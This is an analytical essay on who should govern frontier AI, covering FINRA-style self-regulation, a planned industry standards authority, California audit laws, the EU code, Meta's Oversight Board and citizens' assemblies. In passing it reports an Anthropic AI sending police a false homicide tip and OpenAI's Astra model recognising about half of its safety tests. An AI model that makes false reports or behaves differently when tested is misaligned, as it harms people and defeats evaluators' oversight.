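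Newspapers reported the finding on May 26 and 27, 1994. A later paper by Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris showed that on May 27, dealers in Microsoft and two other large stocks began using odd eighths much more often, and the gap fell by almost half. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to enforce its rules against dealers, who had too much influence over it. NASD agreed to spend $100 million more on enforcement over five years and to give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry. Publicity therefore changed the dealers' conduct before any new board members arrived, and outsiders got the seats because the SEC could insist on it.

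Plenty of misconduct has continued under the reformed board. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used FINRA's own public records and found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Of those who lost their jobs after misconduct, 44% found another in the industry within a year. But the study didn't compare these advisers with similar ones overseen by a government agency, so it can't show whether such an agency would do better.

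In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, the same three economists studied how customers and brokerage firms choose arbitrators for disputes that FINRA administers. Both sides get a random list of names and have the same right to strike some of them off. The economists found that industry-friendly arbitrators were still about 40% more likely to be selected, because the firms use the system repeatedly and know the arbitrators' records better than customers do. Public members who help choose an AI auditor could have the same problem if only the developers know how strict each auditor has been.

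FINRA and NASD also failed to stop Allen Stanford's fraud of about $7 billion, despite several warnings. The SEC failed too, although some of its examiners had suspected a fraud as early as 1997. Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority: Not Self-Regulation After All* (2015) that FINRA no longer answered properly to the industry but had not become accountable to the public as a government agency would be.

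### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI announced on September 15, 2026, that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the details come from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), and the plan they describe could still change.

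Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a provisional name, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for model tests and incident reports and certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They have not said what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

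Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be chief executive of the safety body they may launch, and have also contacted Arati Prabhakar, a former head of the White House science office. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) names both and adds that the body might test models itself. Either could lead independently, but the companies would still have chosen the leader. The published accounts mention no seats for workers, users or the public.

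Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had proposed something stronger in July. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a body that developers would fund and the American government would back. Its board would include representatives of industry, government and open-source developers, with independent technical experts in the majority. Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

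Hassabis told the news site Axios that developers would want to take part because being tested would be prestigious. The chemical industry's experience gives some reason for doubt. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical companies set up a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that the programme's members reduced pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. At the time, the programme had no outside inspections and rarely punished anyone, so companies could benefit from its reputation without improving their practices. Hassabis's proposal would avoid part of this problem because outside experts would test each model.

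In June, Google had suggested a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization that the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Its governors would include independent people and industry representatives. Gondwe (2026) points out in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that Google wanted this regulator to weigh safety against speed to market. A governor who wanted a delay would then have to argue against part of the regulator's mandate. According to Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, developers would certify themselves to the organisation before releasing a much more capable model. It would therefore have less power than a body that could refuse permission.

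The September plan appears to retain the industry funding included in these proposals but leaves out the government. Hassabis has since stepped down from running Google's AI work and become Google DeepMind's chair, and he still calls for international standards.

### Meta's objection

Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. In the statement that Pielemeier and colleagues examined, he opposes review before release and argues that the United States could lose its lead if a model is delayed by even a month. He would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

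His refusal creates a problem for any voluntary body. Suppose that a three-month test costs a member $500 million in sales, and Meta can release a similar model immediately. The test may give the public little protection because Meta's model is available anyway. The other companies' directors would then have good reason to vote for shorter tests, even if a public member objected. Dario Amodei drew a similar conclusion in November, when he wrote that only a legal mandate could ensure universal compliance, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios column.

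Compulsory rules can also help the largest companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture because big developers can absorb its fixed costs and start-ups can't. A $5 million audit would take half the revenue of a company that earns $10 million and almost none of Google's. Hassabis would exempt start-ups, and FINRA lets small firms elect three governors, but the three companies planning the new authority are all very large. Small developers would need either an exemption or reserved seats.

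### California's audit laws

California passed two laws in September 2026 that set standards for auditors who check AI developers' work. Under AB 1405, auditors must register with the state if they check whether companies have the controls that state law requires. An auditor can't take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably seem to impair its judgement. It also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the work under review within the previous year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

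SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary rank for auditors, called an independent verification organization. A state agency will decide which auditors qualify and can withdraw the title from one that lacks independence. The law doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor. A developer sued over harm from its model can mention an audit in court, although a good audit won't settle the case.

Workers and the public lost proposed seats before SB 813 became law. The version that went before a state committee in July would have created a seven-member commission to write the standards. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists its members:

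| Seat on the proposed commission | Who would fill it |
|---|---|
| Larger AI business | The governor's appointee |
| Smaller AI business | The governor's appointee |
| Academic expert in AI safety | The governor's appointee |
| Civil society | The governor's appointee |
| Workers | The governor's appointee |
| Accountancy board | Its president or a deputy |
| State justice department | The attorney general or a deputy |

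Businesses would have held two of the seven votes, so they would have needed two more members to win a contested decision. But the governor would have chosen five members, including those representing workers and civil society.

The signed law has no commission. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state agency must consult "as appropriate" with any of several groups, including labour and consumer organisations. The law also requires working groups, which can advise on standards but can't impose them. These must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so industry is guaranteed a place in the discussion, while a union takes part only if the agency invites it.

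Anthropic's draft federal bill lets the developer under review pay the auditor if the fee doesn't depend on the result. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that AI safety claims still rely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. Anthropic's proposals for federal regulation include assigning assessors at random, which would prevent a developer from picking the most lenient one.

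Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both California laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would add a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. Nine days after signing them, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order that brought forward some deadlines and asked for advice on placing auditors inside frontier companies. Auditors there would see much more, but the order didn't give workers or users a vote over them.

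### The White House accord

The voluntary accord that President Trump signed with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX on September 29, 2026, covers more of the industry than the planned authority would. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on December 3, the companies each agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by January 31, 2027. The committee would review whether its company was complying.

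Meta accepted an external auditor although Zuckerberg objected to joint standards. Under this arrangement, unlike joint standards, each company hires its own auditor, and its own directors review the results. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect those directors. Employees, users and people a model might harm are not represented.

The government's power under the accord is unclear. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, the president's AI task force said that reporting incidents and repairing any damage was "not optional". In *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) call this a striking claim of authority so soon after Trump had approved a voluntary system. A company might obey because it fears the White House, but that would give the president influence without giving the public a right to enforce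 the accord.

### How Europe wrote its code of practice

In September 2024, the European Union began drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI with nearly 1,000 participants. The code describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which requires them to document their models, respect copyright, and manage severe risks from the most capable models. The European Commission's AI Office chose thirteen independent experts to chair and vice-chair four working groups, and these experts wrote the text.

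Participants could attend working group meetings and comment on drafts, but the AI Office also invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that developers would have to follow the code. The lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that this gave large technology companies an unfair advantage. The workshops let developers explain directly to the chairs, who were drafting the code, why a rule wouldn't work, while a charity could send in a written objection as one of hundreds of participants.

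Several provisions changed over three drafts and the final text of July 2025:

| Provision | Earlier draft | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | The first two drafts included it among the main systemic risks | The third draft moved it to a list of risks that developers might consider |
| Risks to fundamental rights | Optional in the third draft | The final code told developers to consider them when identifying further risks |
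| Copyright in datasets from other suppliers | The third draft asked for reasonable efforts to find out how suppliers had collected the material | The final code dropped this measure |

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process after the third draft because it thought the code did too little about threats to reliable information. But developers didn't get everything they wanted. The final code still called for outside evaluators to test the riskiest models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

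These changes don't prove that developers gained their influence through the workshops. Companies also lobbied in public, the American government pressed the Commission over the code, and the chairs had to keep the code within the limits of the Act. Comparing the developers' workshop comments with each new draft would give better evidence than counting participants.

Signing the code was voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still had to comply with the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The Commission could have written common rules itself if the drafters had failed to produce an adequate code. Developers therefore had good reason to take part, since leaving the process would not have freed them from regulation.

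### What makes a seat worth having

Suppose the Standards Authority for Frontier AI gave two of its nine board seats to representatives of hospitals and workers. If the three companies chose the representatives, they could avoid anyone likely to challenge them. Hospitals and unions could choose better advocates for themselves, though the two representatives would still be in the minority.

Companies that fund a standards body voluntarily would have more influence over it than licence fees would give them over a licensing board, because a company that disliked a decision could leave and stop paying. A compulsory fee on all frontier developers would remove that threat, as FINRA's fees do for brokers, but it would require a law.

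| Arrangement | Who chooses the main decision-makers | Who pays | Can a developer or firm stay out? | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Its board and member firms | Member firms | Only by leaving the business | The SEC and the courts |
| Standards Authority, as reported | Apparently the three companies | The three companies | Yes | No government body |
| California's verification organizations | The auditors' own management, with state approval | Usually the company under review | Yes | A state agency can withdraw approval |
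| White House accord | Each company | Each company | Yes | Nobody with clear legal authority |
| EU code | Independent chairs chosen by the AI Office | The Commission ran the process | Yes, but the AI Act still applies | The Commission |

Government oversight of a standards body can help outsiders, as it did when the SEC forced NASD to change its board. But a government can also misuse that power. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits because he doesn't want a regulator under White House control. An administration that could remove public members at will might replace them for blocking a favoured company's model or approving a rival's. Fixed terms and a right to challenge dismissal in court would make that harder, while still letting the government step in if the industry took over the board.

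## Public consultation, oversight boards and citizens' assemblies

Some technology companies have asked the public directly what they should do. Meta went furthest. It first let Facebook's users vote on its rules and later set up a board of outsiders to hear users' appeals. AI developers have so far preferred surveys and small experiments. Campaigners want citizens chosen by lot to have a say in how fast AI advances.

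### Facebook's user votes

From 2009 to 2012, Facebook users could vote on changes to the site's rules. The results were binding on the company only if more than 30% of active users took part, and were otherwise advisory.

In April 2009, more than 600,000 people voted in Facebook's first ballot, on a new statement of principles and rights. Facebook decided to adopt the documents although the vote wasn't binding, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*. Turnout was 0.3% of about 200 million users, and a binding vote needed 30%, or 60 million people. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported that the company's general counsel said it would lower the threshold, but it was still 30% three years later. In June 2012, only 342,632 of 900 million users voted, and Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) reported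 that Facebook ignored the results.

The last vote, that December, was on proposed changes that would end the ballots and let Facebook share users' data with affiliates such as Instagram. Of the 668,872 people who voted, 589,141, or 88%, wanted to keep the old rules. Facebook announced the next day that it would adopt the new ones. Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, defended the decision on the grounds that less than 1% of users had taken part. He added that users' written comments and talks with regulators had led the company to clarify its text on data sharing and privacy.

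The Oxford Internet Institute's *Your voice* called the June 2012 ballot a farce and accused Facebook of designing it to miss the quorum. The company's intentions are hard to prove, but the target was unrealistic. A binding result in December would have needed about 300 million votes in a week, more than twice as many as Americans had cast in the presidential election a month earlier. The rule also treated everyone who didn't vote as if they agreed with the company.

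Facebook's own text took effect after all three ballots. In selectorate theory's terms, about a billion people had a nominal vote by the end, but Mark Zuckerberg didn't need the support of any of them. Polling a random sample of 1,000 users would have avoided the turnout problem, since their answers would usually have been within about three percentage points of those of all users. But Facebook would still have had to agree to follow the results.

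### The Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, is a group of academics, journalists and other outside experts. Users can appeal to it when Meta removes a post or refuses to remove one, and its ruling on that post binds the company. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's general rules. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly but can reject them.

The Oversight Board's decisions bind Meta, but their reach is narrow. In April 2025, the Board ordered Meta to take down three posts, made during riots in Britain the previous summer, that advocated violence against immigrants and Muslims, according to its *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. The riots had ended months earlier. By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions, while Meta's services have billions of users.

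The Oversight Board's advice reaches further. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) estimates that Meta has adopted about 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the Board, and the figure is the Board's own. The Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives a similar figure, 74% of 317, but this includes recommendations that Meta was still working on and some that it said it already followed, which would not have changed its conduct.

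An appendix to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) lists the status of 89 recommendations. Meta had completed 21, was working on 49, classed 17 as long-term and planned no further updates on two. These numbers don't give an overall completion rate, because the list probably leaves out recommendations that Meta finished in earlier years. Some of the completed work affected users. The Board credits its advice for labels on AI-generated images, and the report describes more specific notices to people whose posts Meta removes after government complaints.

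Meta made its most important recent policy change without the Oversight Board. In January 2025, Zuckerberg ended the company's fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Three months later, the Board complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had not said publicly whether it had first assessed their effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to assess those effects, but it couldn't suspend the changes in the meantime.

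Meta consulted its Oversight Board before expanding user-written "community notes", its replacement for fact-checking, to other countries. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Board advised Meta to exclude countries with repressive governments, armed conflicts or upcoming major elections, or to delay the rollout there, but did not tell the company to stop. By September 2026 Meta was planning tests in 16 countries.

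A compliance rate is a poor measure of influence here. If Meta accepts 75 small recommendations out of 100 and makes one enormous change without consultation, the rate is still 75%.

The Board also depends on Meta for money. In 2024 Meta promised it at least $30 million a year for three years. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* cites a report that the company had considered abandoning the project in 2026. In May it instead added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Members who compare the two commitments may wonder whether criticizing Meta puts the Board's funding at risk.

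### What two Board members recommend for AI developers

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos think AI developers should set up similar bodies, with better protection. They want funding that the company can't withdraw. Members would come from around the world and serve fixed, staggered terms, and the company could remove them only for good cause. Yoshino and Lemos also think some of the body's decisions should be binding, and the company should have to respond publicly to the rest. They want members to publish their reasons and judge the company by standards it can't rewrite for its own convenience. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law as its standard.

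Yoshino and Lemos apply these tests to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They call it innovative but object to its secret governing agreement, its one-year terms and the shareholders' power to override it. They also note that nobody can enforce the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models.

The two are members of the Board, so they have an interest in its reputation, but they don't simply recommend copying the Board. Meta could hardly have considered abandoning a body whose funding it couldn't cut off.

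Review needs to happen earlier for models than for posts. The Board usually hears a case after Meta has decided it, and Meta can correct a mistake by restoring the post or taking it down. A developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights can't get them back. An AI board that waited for users' appeals would spend its time on individual answers from models that were already public. To influence a release, it would need the right to take up the case beforehand, and the company would have to show it the test results. Yoshino and Lemos want accountability before a catastrophe, so a charter based on their proposal should make the board's decisions on releases binding.

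### Public input into AI models

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a model, which is a list of principles that a developer uses in training. The model revises its own answers to fit the principles and then learns from the revised versions.

The participants, chosen to resemble the adult population, used a website called Polis, where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers combined the statements with wide support into a constitution, and estimated that about half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. They trained one small model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other on a test covering nine social categories, such as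 age and disability, and did about as well at mathematics and general knowledge.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. However, Anthropic kept its own constitution for Claude and in 2024 added only one principle from the project, about respecting disability rights. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and from the model itself.

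The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, criticises the organisers for telling participants too little. It quotes statements such as "AI should be more convenient", which would be hard to train a model on. The criticism seems fair, because voting on a website doesn't teach people how language models work. But a better-informed group would have had no more power, since Anthropic decided what to do with the result.

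OpenAI's programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, also began in 2023. It chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to develop ways of collecting the public's views. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could do. The Odyssean Institute argues that OpenAI asked how systems like its own could improve democracy, when it should have asked how to develop those systems democratically.

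OpenAI's later collective alignment project had a more direct effect. In 2025 the company asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to contested questions and explain their choices. It compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that they mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI decided whether to change the document, and did so on some points but not others.

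Companies can easily consult more people. Anthropic used an AI interviewer in 2025 to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week, according to Landemore. Meta and Stanford University brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality, and later held two smaller forums on generative AI. At the forums, participants met in small online groups and heard one another's reasons, which they couldn't do in a survey.

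### Influence on behaviour and influence on release

Participants in these AI projects said how a model should behave or what they hoped to do with it, but they could not decide whether a company should build a model or when to release it.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) identifies points in AI development where a group could make a collective decision. The earliest is authorisation, which settles whether anyone should build a system for a particular purpose. Later decisions concern the training data, its labels, the model's design and the goals the model learns to pursue. A constitution mainly affects those goals, so the public could write all of it and still have no influence on the other decisions.

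A public constitution could require the chatbot that took the translator's work to admit when it is unsure of a translation. That would help her former clients, but the constitution couldn't delay the chatbot's release. Similarly, a constitution can require a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks, which is a real safeguard. But if testers find that users can easily get round the refusals, somebody has to decide whether to release the model anyway, and so far the public has had no part in that decision.

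Companies have a reason to prefer questions about model behaviour. A model that fits users' values is probably a better product, whereas a three-month delay costs the company money. The Odyssean Institute compares OpenAI's programme to market research, which seems harsh but does explain why the company asked some questions and not others.

### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to represent a population, who hear evidence, discuss a question and make recommendations or decisions. DemocracyNext, an organisation that supports such assemblies, counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar bodies worldwide. It acknowledges that they are slow, expensive and hard to run on a large scale.

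Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually choose its members in two stages. They might write to 20,000 randomly chosen households and get 1,000 volunteers. They then pick 100 of those at random, using quotas to match the population in age, sex, region and education. Payment and childcare help people attend who otherwise couldn't. The match is never perfect, because the 5% who volunteered probably care more about politics than the rest.

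Chance can also affect the result in a small assembly. If 60% of the public wants slower AI development, a purely random group of 100 has about a 3% chance of lacking a majority in favor. If 55% of the public wants it, that chance rises to about 18%. An assembly on a closely divided question should therefore have more members or require a larger majority.

Members next hear from experts and campaigners on different sides, question them and discuss the evidence in small groups with a trained facilitator. They draft proposals, hear objections to them and then vote, often by secret ballot. The organisers strongly influence the result because they choose the question and the speakers. If AI developers paid for an assembly and supplied all its experts, members might never hear that outside testers had doubts about a model. A committee of people who disagree can reduce this risk by approving the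 speakers and briefing papers.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, distinguishes four possible jobs:

| Job | Suitable for an assembly? |
|---|---|
| Deciding what society values and how much risk it will accept | Yes |
| Finding the cause of a technical incident | No, because it needs speed, expertise and sometimes secrecy |
| Responding to an emergency | Only by setting limits for officials in advance |
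| Reviewing afterwards whether an institution acted properly | Yes |

This division fits the earlier distinction between judging a test and judging what risk is acceptable. It also helps with the example of a developer that plans a release in six weeks. An assembly couldn't recruit its members in that time, but one that had met the year before could have set a rule that applied to the release, for instance that no model is released while independent testers can't say whether it is safe. A legal body would need to enforce the rule, since the assembly would have disbanded.

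### What governments did with assemblies' advice

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate shows that a leader may not fully keep a promise to act on an assembly's proposals. President Emmanuel Macron said he would send its proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The 150 members met between October 2019 and June 2020 and made 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends.

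In 2021, the news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted about 10% of the 149 proposals unchanged and 37% in a weaker form, and had rejected the other 53%. The government reported a much higher share as adopted because it counted partial measures. When the members met again to judge the government's response, they gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

Some proposals still became law in 2021, and the government might have done less without the convention. But Macron could still decide which proposals went ahead, so he kept his promise only while it was convenient for him.

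Ireland's assemblies have a better reputation, mainly because of two referendums. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended allowing same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62% of voters approved it in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended allowing abortion, and 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban in 2018.

The full record is more mixed. The first convention reported on ten subjects, and by 2024 only four had led to a referendum. Voters approved same-sex marriage and the removal of the offence of blasphemy, but rejected a lower minimum age for presidents and a change to the constitution's wording on women's duties in the home. Not every recommendation needed a referendum, so the count doesn't cover everything the government adopted. Still, governments acted quickly on some subjects, delayed others for a decade and did not act on several.

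Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, so the assemblies' advice on marriage and abortion led to votes that politicians had to obey. The assemblies also helped politicians who wanted to act but feared the issue. Most countries have no comparable requirement to hold a vote on AI. A company or government that asked an assembly about model releases could do what Macron did and adopt only the advice it liked, while praising the members.

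### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In August 2026 Landemore proposed a worldwide consultation in three stages. AI models would first interview hundreds of millions of people through existing chatbots and summarise their views within months. Groups of people would then debate the results online. Finally, national and local assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could approve, amend or replace the earlier text.

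The first stage would be fast, but it would depend on the companies it was meant to guide. Landemore admits this problem and cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with people in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person surveyed, and in some cases the values were more secular or individualist than those of any society. A summary by such a model could misrepresent what people had said. Humans could correct the text in the later stages if they had time.

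She expects the final document to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. This could matter over decades, but it would give a chief executive little reason to delay a model next month.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), published the following month, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, compare the race between companies and between countries to a stag hunt. In this game, hunters can share a stag if they all cooperate, but each is tempted to catch a hare alone because he doesn't trust the others to stay.

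A numerical example shows why trust matters in this game. Suppose the United States and China each get 4 if both slow down. A country that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gets nothing. If p is the chance that the other side slows down, slowing down is better when

4p > 3

So each country needs to be more than 75% sure of the other. Landemore and Tang want to provide that confidence through inspection and a witness that every side finds credible. They think evaluators engaged by the companies, using the companies' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival government. They therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents the world's population and is independent of companies and governments.

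More confidence helps only if the race really is a stag hunt. If racing alone were worth 5, a country would do better by racing even when it was certain the other would slow down. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth M, winning the race safely is worth L, and racing alone has a chance d of a disaster that leaves the winner with nothing. Racing alone is then better when

(1 − d)L > M

If winning is worth twice as much as a shared slowdown, a government would prefer to race unless it put the risk of disaster above 50%. Landemore and Tang believe that a lead gained by racing might ruin everyone, including the leader. President Trump has dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). For someone with his view of the risk, proof that China had slowed down might be a reason to go faster. An assembly might still change such a government's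 policy by persuading its voters that the danger is real, but that is a different task from acting as a witness and takes longer.

Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas once proposed adding a global citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or replacing the appointed directors with one, according to Democracy Without Borders. Such an assembly could dismiss a chief executive, who would therefore need its support. It would also face the threat that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023, that most of the staff would leave.

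### A citizens' council that chooses constitutions

Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar who called Anthropic's trust a gamble on character, wants the government to use its purchasing power to influence how developers train AI models. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) describes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years. After three months of training, they would choose three constitutions for AI models. A developer that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

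Draft constitutions would come from outside the council. AI companies, universities and nonprofits could submit them, as could members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures online. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test how models behaved under each draft and could call the council back if new capabilities made a chosen constitution inadequate.

This proposal has a penalty that most consultations lack, but companies could choose to accept it. A developer would comply if the contracts were worth more than the cost of changing its models. OpenAI received a contract worth up to $200 million from the Department of Defense in 2025. A company that would lose $300 million in consumer sales by adopting a strict constitution would do better to give up a $200 million contract.

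A developer could also sell a compliant model to the government and a less careful one to everyone else, because Frazier would let developers offer other models trained to different standards. He expects large firms to want the government's version too, which would make selling two models less attractive. Banks and hospitals might want it, but people who want a chatbot that refuses fewer requests are less likely to.

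The council's choices would also depend on the drafts it received. If every company submitted a constitution that left it free to set its own release dates, choosing the best-written one would give the council no say over release. The public's right to submit drafts is therefore important, and a large campaign could collect 100,000 signatures. But a constitution mainly governs how a model behaves, so Congress would have to add a condition about testing or release before the contracts could affect the pace of development.

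### Whether the public wants something different

Giving the public more power would change little if it wanted the same things as the people in charge. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five American polls from 2026, which suggest that the public wants slower development. The figures below are percentages.

| Poll | View it measured | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
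|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fox News, January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59 | 64 | 54 |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | Companies should stop or slow development | 55 | 68 | 41 |
| Quinnipiac, September | Companies should stop or slow development until someone can evaluate safety | 77 | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 64 | 76 | 54 |
| Economist/YouGov, October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71 | 82 | 59 |

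The wording of the question makes a large difference. Quinnipiac and CBS polled people about a week apart, but support for stopping or slowing AI development was 22 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll. Its question mentioned safety, so people who would accept fast development after proper tests could agree with it. In the CBS poll, 37% wanted to keep the current pace. Only 5% and 7% of people in the two polls wanted companies to speed up.

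Majorities in both parties also seem willing to accept some delay. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Wiblin favours strong regulation, but the party figures in Hendrix's collection are consistent with this, except for Republicans in the CBS poll.

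Polls are a limited guide to what representatives would do. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that they give only a broad indication of how people might judge particular proposals. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about her job, her electricity bill or the end of the world, and each worry calls for a different policy. She may also use a chatbot every day and want to keep today's model, while wanting companies to take longer over the next one.

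The comparison with controllers is also complicated, because several of them say they agree with the public. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Landemore and Tang report that more than 1,300 employees at leading AI companies have asked the American government to back an international slowdown. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, blames competition for the gap between what these people say and what their companies do. Any company that waits gives its rivals time to win over its customers, investors and researchers.

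If Rodriguez is right, public directors at one company would face the same pressure. The polls would then be a better argument for a licensing board or a law that binds every developer than for putting public directors on one company's board.

But controllers' stated wishes may not be their real ones. Eunews points out that Altman has since said that pacing doesn't mean stopping, and that Amodei would limit any slowdown to the size of America's lead over China. Rodriguez also reports that OpenAI released its Astra model even though testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe, partly because the model recognised about half of their tests. OpenAI could have waited, as it had earlier paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security. A council that shared the view of the 77% in Quinnipiac's poll would at least have had to ask why OpenAI didn't wait longer.

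### People in other countries

American polls cover about 4% of the people whom American models affect, and opinion elsewhere can be very different. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The question was about products, not the speed of development, and opinions may have changed since, but the gap makes a single world opinion on AI seem unlikely. Landemore expects people in Western countries to emphasise privacy and caution, and people in Africa and India to care more about development and control over their own data.

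Most forms of representation leave these people out. An American licensing board would answer to American officials, and Frazier's council would consist of Americans. Worker directors would mostly represent staff in a few rich cities. The Oversight Board does better because its members come from several regions, which suits a company with 95% of its users outside the United States. Eumans, a European citizens' movement, complains in Eunews that a handful of companies and two governments set almost all the terms of AI development.

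*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) describes a wider forum that the United Nations has created. In July 2026, the UN published the first assessment by a scientific panel of 40 researchers, which all 193 member states had voted to establish. It also held a Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva that month. Researchers and governments conduct these discussions, and a campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to add citizens' assemblies to the process.

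A global assembly would include everyone in principle, but its membership would seem strange to the governments with the most power over AI. If 150 members matched the world's population, about 27 would come from India, 26 from China and six from the United States. The American government would have to let those 150 people influence the pace of its most valuable companies. National assemblies, which Landemore includes in her third stage, might be easier to accept because each government would hear from its own citizens first. But China's government would decide who could organise an assembly there and what its members could hear, so Americans would have little reason to trust the result.

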